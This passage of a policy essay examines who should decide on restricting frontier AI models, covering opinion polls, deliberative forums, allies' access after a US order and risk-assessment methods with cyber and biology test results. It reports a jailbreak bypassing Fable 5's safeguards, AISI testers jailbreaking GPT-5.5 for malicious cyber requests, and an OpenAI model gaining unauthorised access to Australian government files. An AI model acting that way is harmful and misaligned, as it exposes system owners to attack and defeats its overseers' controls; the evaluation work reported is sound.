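| AI Policy Institute | "Which approach to reviewing advanced AI models would you prefer?" | 65% required review before release, 22% voluntary |
| Verasight | Federal authority to block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk" | 81% support, 19% oppose |
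| Verasight | Who should "generally have the final say" in safety disputes | 49% the government, 15% AI companies, 35% not sure |
| Program for Public Consultation | "In conclusion, do you favor or oppose this proposal?" (tests for decision-making AI) | 79% favour, 20% oppose |

In Verasight's results, support for government control was 81% on the first question and 49% on the second, which asked about cases where companies disagree with the government. Much of this apparent drop comes from the second question letting people say they were unsure, which the first did not. Among those who picked a side on the second question, about 77% chose the government. The first question also assumed that someone had found a risk, which is what the government and Anthropic were arguing about in June.

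The AI Policy Institute reports that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, and presents this as evidence that wording makes little difference. But the questions described different policies, so the range can't isolate the effect of wording. A better test is to compare two questions in which the institute offered nearly the same policy against different alternatives. Support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI was 63% when the only other choice was no regulation and 21% when the other choice was mandatory safety measures, so a campaigner could truthfully quote either number.

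Verasight also ran a randomised experiment on a proposal to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. Support was 69% when the question mentioned only "a Senator" and 64% when it named Bernie Sanders, who had proposed it. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Naming the president or a company in a poll about an AI model could similarly affect the answers.

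People in the Maryland survey often found both sides persuasive. The argument that testing would give federal officials excessive power convinced 69% of them, yet 79% favoured the tests in the end. Support is therefore less likely to come only from people who haven't heard the objections. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports that support had barely changed from 81% in 2024. But a loan program is very different from a model that can attack hospitals, so the result is only indirect evidence of opinion about frontier models.

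These surveys are good evidence that a law requiring tests would be popular. They are much less useful for setting a threshold, because the pollsters didn't ask how likely a disaster must be before the government should act or how long people would wait for a useful product.

### Whom people trust to decide

Americans trust independent experts more than either government or companies to make decisions about AI. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, conducted from 1 November to 11 December 2025. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43% chose independent experts, 20% the federal government and 15% AI companies. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but the result does not favour AI companies.

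People may trust experts to test AI models without wanting them to decide how to act on the results. According to Gallup, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests. When asked who should write the rules, 54% named the government and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set. This overlap suggests that many people want both involved. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that respondents to a survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026, wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. Polls that make respondents choose between the two can't capture this preference.

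Trust in the government also seems to depend on who runs it. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey in which Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. In the autumn, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But in Verasight's June survey, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans would give the government the final say. Many Democrats apparently distinguish between the government's power to decide and the administration that currently holds it.

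### Deliberation on AI

In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey a sample of the population, give participants balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers the same questions without deliberating, which helps researchers separate the effect of the discussion from that of news between the surveys. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, who usually have to agree on recommendations, participants only record their own opinions.

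Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab began running such polls on generative AI with Meta in 2023, when 1,545 people took part. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) found in *Meta Community Forum* that opinions changed significantly on some questions, and that the views of AI users and non-users moved closer together. Taking part can evidently change people's habits as well as their opinions. After a later forum, which had a control group of about 1,000, the share of participants in Turkey who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

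In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on a Colorado law about AI that makes decisions in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A sample of 52 has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so the Colorado results could reveal only large differences among Coloradans.

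Neither group had any authority over the law, so the citizens who had deliberated could only offer opinions. The legislature had already delayed the law until June 2026. *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports that a policy working group agreed on a replacement framework in March. People with a direct stake in the law negotiated the new text, including a representative of school executives, who worried that smaller districts lacked the staff to comply.

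The largest recent exercise with companies was the November 2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for their users. Its 503 participants came from the United States and India, and its partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance, and some also answered participants' questions.

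Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finishing an action. This is more informative than a yes or no because it shows developers which safeguard would change people's minds. But neither Stanford's account nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) commits any company to following the results. Meta calls consultation a step towards understanding what people expect.

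The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that advised the forum, also runs its own Global Dialogues. The ninth round reached 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The group says the exercise is not a nationally representative poll, so the figure doesn't measure world opinion.

Governments have sponsored deliberation too. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, convened a panel of 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss European AI policy. This panel and the other exercises dealt with AI in general or with particular uses, and none decided whether a developer should withhold a frontier model.

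### Who sets the agenda, and who listens

A sponsor can shape the result of a deliberation by choosing the question. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* described the forum's subject as questions the AI industry was already considering. Meta's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users saw the most value in them. Both presuppose that companies will release agents. A participant who opposed release could ask for safeguards, but neither question was about whether companies should release agents.

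A technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr examines who commissioned deliberative projects driven by big technology companies, what remit the projects had and what came of them, according to The Living Library. The same questions apply to government-sponsored projects, since a minister can also keep an awkward option off the agenda. Organisers can reduce the problem by letting participants add questions and by giving an independent body control of the remit. Timing also matters because, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* observes, companies are already deploying agents and so deciding in practice questions that are still being debated.

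Sponsors of a public consultation can also ignore the answers. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2026 surveys across competitive US states and districts, respondents estimated on average that federal elected officials make the decision most Americans would make only 35% of the time, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). These estimates don't measure how officials vote, but they help explain why people might see little point in another consultation.

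An assembly has more influence when its results feed into a process that ends in a decision. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. Making an assembly's recommendations binding would be harder to defend, because the public did not elect its members and cannot vote them out. As a reasonable middle course, the government or company could promise beforehand to answer each recommendation in public by a fixed date and explain any refusal.

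Participants also depend on the experts they hear, especially on frontier models, because few members could test a claim themselves. An assembly on the Fable bypass would probably have opposed the order if it had heard only from the security specialists who defended the model, but might have supported the order if it had heard only from officials worried about Chinese access. The Maryland researchers asked experts from each side of the debate to review their briefing, which protects against obvious bias but not against a mistake that both sides share.

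Elected legislators also depend on experts, so this dependence is a weak reason to prefer a committee to an assembly. An assembly's organisers can at least publish the list of speakers and the briefing. For an important threshold, they could also run two assemblies with different experts. If both recommended similar limits, the choice of experts probably did not decide the result.

Public deliberation can also depend on AI software. The Industry-Wide Forum took place on a platform that uses AI to assist the discussion. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern such tools. If a developer's model moderated or summarised a debate about restricting that developer's products, participants would have good reason to ask for the full transcript.

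## Decisions that bind people in other countries

An election gives a government authority over its own voters, but its decisions about AI models also affect people who cannot vote it out. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off users around the world. A decision to let a company train and release a model can affect people just as widely. Australians, for example, have no vote on the American rules that OpenAI follows. In September their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

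Good democratic procedures at home can still produce decisions that harm the world overall, because voters may consider only their own country. Suppose releasing a model would bring its home country $10 billion in benefits and $4 billion in damage from cyberattacks, while people abroad would suffer $12 billion in damage and gain almost nothing. Such voters, even if well informed, would approve the release because their country would gain a net $6 billion, although the world would lose about $6 billion. The same voters can also be too strict. A restriction that saves them $2 billion and costs them $1 billion will look sensible to them even if foreign companies lose $5 billion worth of protection.

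### Who belongs to the public

Political theorists call the question of who belongs to a democratic people the boundary problem. A people cannot settle this question by vote, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

The "all affected" principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It fits the idea that people should have a say in serious risks that others impose on them. For a model with strong hacking capabilities, those affected would include hospital patients in Poland and software firms in Kenya. The standard objection is that the principle includes too many people and never yields a stable list. The philosopher Robert Goodin, who is sympathetic to the principle, argued in 2007 that who is affected depends on which options are under consideration, so nobody can draw up the list of voters before the agenda exists. He concluded that the principle,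 taken strictly, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

The "all subjected" principle gives a say only to people who must obey a decision. This group is smaller and clearer, and consists mostly of people who live under a state's laws. The usual objection is that the principle leaves out people who don't have to obey a decision but are harmed by it. Because Lutnick's order was directed at Anthropic, a French company that lost access to Fable 5 had no order to obey and so, on a strict reading, no claim to be heard. A government could therefore avoid answering to foreigners by giving its orders to their supplier.

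Even the narrower principle includes some people without a vote. Foreign nationals living in the United States must obey federal law but cannot vote in federal elections. US export law can also apply to a product after it has left the country. Where a re-export licence is required, a foreign company needs American permission to pass the technology on. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), waived the licence requirement for both exports and re-exports.

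Philosophers have had a similar argument about immigration. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that border controls coerce foreigners, who should therefore take part in deciding them. David Miller replied that keeping someone out of one country is not coercion if they still have reasonable options elsewhere. On Miller's view, the strength of a foreign user's complaint about a restricted model would depend on the user's alternatives.

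People in other countries can have a say in a decision without having a vote. Before cutting off a service, a state could warn foreign governments, hear their evidence and publish reasons that address the harm to their citizens. None of these steps requires an exact list of voters, so they avoid the main objection to the "all affected" principle. They also protect people much less than a vote would, because a government can hear the evidence and still do what it had planned.

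### Allies ask for access

At first, foreign governments mostly had to ask the companies for access. In May Anthropic refused to give EU regulators access to Mythos, while OpenAI offered the EU its latest model, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. Three Japanese banks reportedly got access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests but does not prove that diplomacy helped.

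After the June order, allies also had to ask Washington for access. At the G7 summit of wealthy democracies in Evian, national representatives and Commerce Secretary Lutnick discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which diplomats told Reuters could be countries or companies (Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*). Ten days later Lutnick used the same phrase in his letter, but his list named only American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of those organisations regained access to Mythos 5, but the allied governments that had asked for it at the summit did not.

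In late June, the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, writes that France had dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy US export controls on chip-making equipment. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, also wanted a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal one.

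In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Anthropic's Mythos 5, three months after its release. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

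Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*), so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

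Britain lost and regained access within three weeks, though no published rule changed. Conner points out that the administration's unpublished review framework leaves open whether companies may share models with foreign governments. Neither an ally that hasn't seen the framework nor a company that has promised to let that ally test its models can plan around it.

### A supplier that another state can switch off

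After the June order, losing access to AI models was no longer just a theoretical risk for foreign businesses. Legion, a legal technology company with offices in Canada, sued the US government, alleging that losing Anthropic's models had seriously affected its business there. Anthropic has also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm analysis that describes the case (Mondaq, 2026).

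That change could make a future order easier to impose. In June, American customers lost both models too, so they had good reason to complain to their representatives. If the company can check nationality next time, only foreigners will lose access, and American voters will have much less reason to object.

European researchers agreed that the shutdown was a warning. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is used throughout the economy, so losing access to it in a diplomatic dispute could seriously damage the economy as well as weaken defence (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners.

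Reiners thinks the fear of a deliberate "kill switch" is exaggerated. He describes the order as a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, made with the only tool officials had, and argues that Washington could pressure its allies without ordering some of its most profitable companies to stop serving customers. He is probably right about the motive in June, but a hospital that depends on a model loses it suddenly whether officials act in haste or mean to apply pressure. Ballesteros, in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, accepts that Europe was not simply the target but still concludes that access can come to depend overnight on another state's discretion.

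### A state's duty to its own citizens

A senior US official defended the request about British testing by saying that the developers were American companies and that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). There is a serious moral argument for this. A government owes its citizens more than it owes strangers because they pay for it, obey it and rely on it for protection. Giving more organisations access also gives rival states more places from which to steal a model or use it secretly, and US officials already suspected one of Anthropic's foreign partners of having ties to China.

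This argument supports letting American agencies have access first, but it is a weaker defence of keeping allies out indefinitely, because the reason for the delay no longer applies once American systems are secure. Keeping allies out also leaves some flaws undiscovered. A repair to a widely used browser protects people everywhere, whoever finds the flaw, but no American company will check the software that a British ministry wrote for itself. Narayan said that two government pilots using frontier AI had identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

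A state that puts its citizens first is still not entitled to harm outsiders. Most people think the duty not to endanger strangers is stronger than the duty to help them, so a foreigner has a stronger complaint about the reckless release of a model than about a refusal to share one. Foreigners have both complaints when American models make attacks easier around the world and the American government withholds the best defence from the people under attack.

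The same principle permits other governments to protect their own citizens, including from dependence on the United States. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in July that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reprinted as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### Access agreements

Reiners wants the United States to guarantee its allies access, arguing that uncertainty pushes Europeans towards Chinese open-weight models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute wants Europe to bargain for access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. The economist Caffarra (2026) rejects this kind of exchange in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She thinks offering American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks would only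 deepen Europe's dependence on them.

An agreement's reliability also depends on the government behind it, because no contract can oblige an American company to defy a lawful order from Washington. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European services, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The promise is useful, but customers could still lose access during the case, and Anthropic chose to negotiate over the June order instead of suing.

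Most of the world would remain outside any such agreement, since poorer countries have little to bargain with. Even partner countries may give more than they get. In November nine countries, including the UK, Japan and India, signed a declaration with the United States on protecting AI supply chains, agreeing to act together against theft and smuggling of the technology (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). VOA's account mentions no promise of access to models in return.

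### Joint testing

Several governments could test models together, so each would see the evidence about risks to its own people. The UK moved in this direction in April, when Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said it would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada and publish advice on how to evaluate models (ARY News' *UK Collaborates on Global AI Security Efforts* (2026)). Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, went further, telling Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls so that countries apply similar standards instead of having them imposed.

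Joint testing still needs the cooperation of the developer and, in practice, the US government. RUSI adds that developers hesitate to let the EU's AI Office examine their models because it is also a regulator. The British institute can't block a release, which probably makes companies more willing to give it access. Foreign testers may therefore get access only if they have little power to act on the dangers they find.

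### International thresholds

Governments could also agree on a level of risk that no country would let its developers exceed. This comes closest to giving affected people a shared say. In September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead on a global agreement on AI. On the same trip he told business leaders that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards, according to Business Standard. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". In October, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement, led by Norway and Finland, calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain did not sign and that the statement is only a call to action.

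The signatories are mostly middle powers, which have some influence but far less than the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based. Those two countries have been discussing narrower measures. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said they would work on ways to warn each other of safety problems and share testing methods. An emergency notification system that officials had discussed in September was still not operating. The summit produced no significant agreement, according to a Financial Times column translated in Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*.

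Even a successful treaty would represent governments, including some that their people did not elect. Chatham House gives Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed the October statement, as examples of non-democracies. Countries would also disagree about where to set the limit, because a country with well-defended hospitals can tolerate a more dangerous model than a country without them. A shared limit on releases would not settle who may use the models that stay restricted.

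### Domestic and open-weight models

A country that runs its own model does not need another government's permission to use it. In December eight large European companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, promised joint projects on computing, chips and industrial AI. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the previous year (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)). Canada has given up on a comprehensive AI law and is pursuing domestic capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

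The EU estimates that technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion of investment (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*). It is raising about €30 billion, or 6% of that sum, for seven large AI computing centres. Geiping said that Mistral had fallen far behind and that Europe lacked the data centres and electricity it would need to catch up. European businesses may not wait, since many put performance ahead of sovereignty (Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together.

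Open-weight models are a cheaper way to avoid depending on a single supplier, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times, argues that such models end the dependence that lets one government switch off another country's capability. That is true of copies a country already has, but it does not guarantee access to the next version. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep publishing their weights, and he thinks Europe needs several providers of its own.

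The boundary problem applies to publishing weights as well as to restricting access. If France released a powerful open-weight model to escape American control, Kenyan companies would gain a tool that no foreign government could switch off. But criminals could use the same model to attack Kenyan hospitals, and Kenyans would have had no vote on the release.

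## How a risk assessment can justify a restriction

A risk assessment is a documented judgement of how likely and how severe a model's harms are. To justify restricting access, it has to establish more than that the model can do something dangerous. Assessors name a threat, measure what the model can do, and estimate how much it would help a real attacker who already has other tools. They then account for safeguards and defences, estimate the harm, and weigh it against the benefits people would lose. Finally, someone compares the result with a limit on acceptable risk.

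A mistake at any step, including failing to agree on the threat, can reverse the decision. In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, security experts assessed a bypass of its safeguards, while some officials were reportedly worried about a China-linked group with access to Mythos.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Some of the co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Their framework asks assessors to:

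1. name the threat, including who would attack and with what resources;
2. describe the existing risk without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence of the risk that open models add;
5. consider how easily society could defend against the added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from scam emails to biological weapons, against this list and judged six incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but they could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger.

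The framework can also support a finding of high risk. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open image models, because the models had made it much easier for people without expertise to produce sexual images of a particular person, and defences were weak. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. The finding on software flaws dates from early 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, so it needs fresh evidence now.

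An assessor also has to choose what to compare the model with. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that the baseline could be a world without AI, the developer's own earlier models, or rivals' models. If it includes models that rivals are expected to release, any developer can excuse a reckless release by predicting that its rivals will do the same.

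Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose a rule lets each release raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by up to 1 percentage point. Ten releases that each add half a point would all pass, yet together they would add 5 points. A regulator can catch this accumulation by also measuring the total rise since a fixed date.

### A worked calculation

A simple formula brings the main estimates together:

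**Added expected harm = rise in the probability of a harmful event × severity of the event × share of attackers with no equivalent substitute**

The rise in probability here is the rise that would occur if no attacker had a comparable tool. The last term then excludes attackers who already have one and so would gain nothing. The formula treats all attackers as equally dangerous, so it will overstate the harm if those without a comparable tool are mostly unskilled.

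Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that is good at breaking into hospital networks, and a government is considering a one-year ban on publication. The numbers below are invented. Assessors estimate the chance of an attack that shuts down many hospitals at 2% a year, rising to 5% if every attacker gained a tool like this for the first time. They value the damage from such an attack, including deaths, at $4 billion, and think 40% of capable attackers have no equivalent tool.

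The added expected harm is 3% × $4 billion × 40%, or $48 million. The ban would cost programmers, researchers and hospital security staff $30 million in lost benefits. Its net benefit is $18 million, assuming that it keeps the model from every attacker.

The table changes only the share of attackers who have no substitute.

| Attackers with no equivalent substitute | Added expected harm | Compared with $30 million in lost benefits |
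|---|---|---|
| 80% | $96 million | Ban |
| 40% | $48 million | Ban |
| 25% | $30 million | Even |
| 10% | $12 million | Publish |

The decision reverses when the share is 25%. With the share back at 40%, it also reverses if the rise in probability is less than about 1.9 percentage points, rather than the 3 used above. Assessors who can't tell a rise of 1 point from a rise of 3 therefore can't say which choice is better, however carefully they have estimated everything else.

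Safeguards can also change whether a ban is justified. If the company kept the model on its own servers and its safeguards stopped three quarters of the added attacks, the expected harm would fall to $12 million, and banning the hosted version would cost more than it saved. This reduction wouldn't apply if the company published the weights, because users could remove the safeguards.

The totals also don't show who gains and who loses, since the programmers who go without a useful tool are mostly different people from the patients whose hospital might shut. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers, so it supplies only part of the calculation.

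### What the cyber tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed outside evidence on what frontier models can do. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests that began with short exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

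A real attack requires many such steps in sequence, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

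With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be due to luck. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The evidence for a restriction based on April's results would therefore have been partly out of date within weeks, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

These results show that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The tests can also understate a model's ability. Performance was still improving when attempts reached the computing limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more computing.

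AISI also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing. It measures the length of tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimate is least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

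For the hospital calculation, such tests show whether a model could carry out the attack, but not how many criminals would try, whether they would get into the network, or how much more often they would succeed than they do now. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* also warns that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

### What the biology trial measured

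A randomised trial can come closer to measuring what a model adds, because it compares people who have the model with similar people who do not. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to have access to either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people).

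Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Many people had expected the models to help more because they scored well on written biology tests. In a companion study, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants with models and 12% of those without would complete the tasks.

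Hong and colleagues still found signs that the models helped somewhat. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Participants with models also got further through the procedures, completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps at higher rates. The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, a modest hindrance, to 2.62 times.

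A range that wide could support either restricting access or allowing it. For example, if the same ratios applied to an attack with a 1% yearly chance, the model might lower that chance to 0.75% or raise it to 2.6%. Real attacks also depend on steps the trial left out, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the more capable models that companies restricted in 2026, or about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues say it may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Novices also had trouble using the models effectively, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

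### Substitutes and imperfect safeguards

Attackers can turn to other models, which can undermine a restriction soon after it begins. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On expert-level hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, but OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 generally available, as Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April.

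Similar scores don't prove that the two models were equally useful to a criminal, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards. But in six hours AISI's testers developed a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its protections, but AISI could not verify the final version. An assessor might reasonably conclude that skilled attackers could use GPT-5.5 in place of Claude Mythos but that beginners, who may be unable to find such a jailbreak, could not.

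Downloadable models are more dependable substitutes because nobody can cut off their users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

In the hospital example, suppose an equivalent open model appears after six months. The first half of the ban would prevent $24 million of expected harm at a cost of $15 million. The second half would cost another $15 million and prevent almost nothing. A restriction can therefore stop being justified within months, even if the decision to impose it was correct.

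Governments can check whether an open model has caught up with leading closed models before its weights are published, which can't be undone. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was already offering and planned to publish as open weights within days. Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on preliminary cyber tests, which suggested that publishing its weights would help attackers less than publishing those of a leading closed model.

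Defenders can also use other models, which reduces the benefits lost to a restriction. When AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in one of its own systems, every model found something worth fixing. A hospital without access to the best model can therefore still improve its security, though it may miss flaws that only the best model would find.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

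Once assessors have estimated a risk, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a restriction or stronger safeguards, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, which GPT-6 Astra crossed in September. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a law could prohibit any release that would raise the yearly chance of a mass hospital shutdown by more than 1 percentage point.

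A legal limit on added risk and a capability threshold can lead to different decisions about the same model. In the worked example, the model adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack (3 points × the 40% of attackers without substitutes), so it would exceed the legal limit. If a rival's release cut that share of attackers to 10%, the model would add only 0.3 points and fall within the limit. Under a capability threshold based on taking over a simulated hospital network, the result would be the same in both cases because the model's abilities would not have changed.

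Other industries have long used risk thresholds. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

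Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large disasters. Under Dutch nuclear rules, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely. The FRONTIER Act's limit of 50 people or $1 billion, by contrast, covers only how severe a disaster is, not how likely it is.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because they concern the harm people care about. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know about their models, and governments, who know more about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They also want safety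 measures other than a ban to be available when a model crosses a capability threshold.

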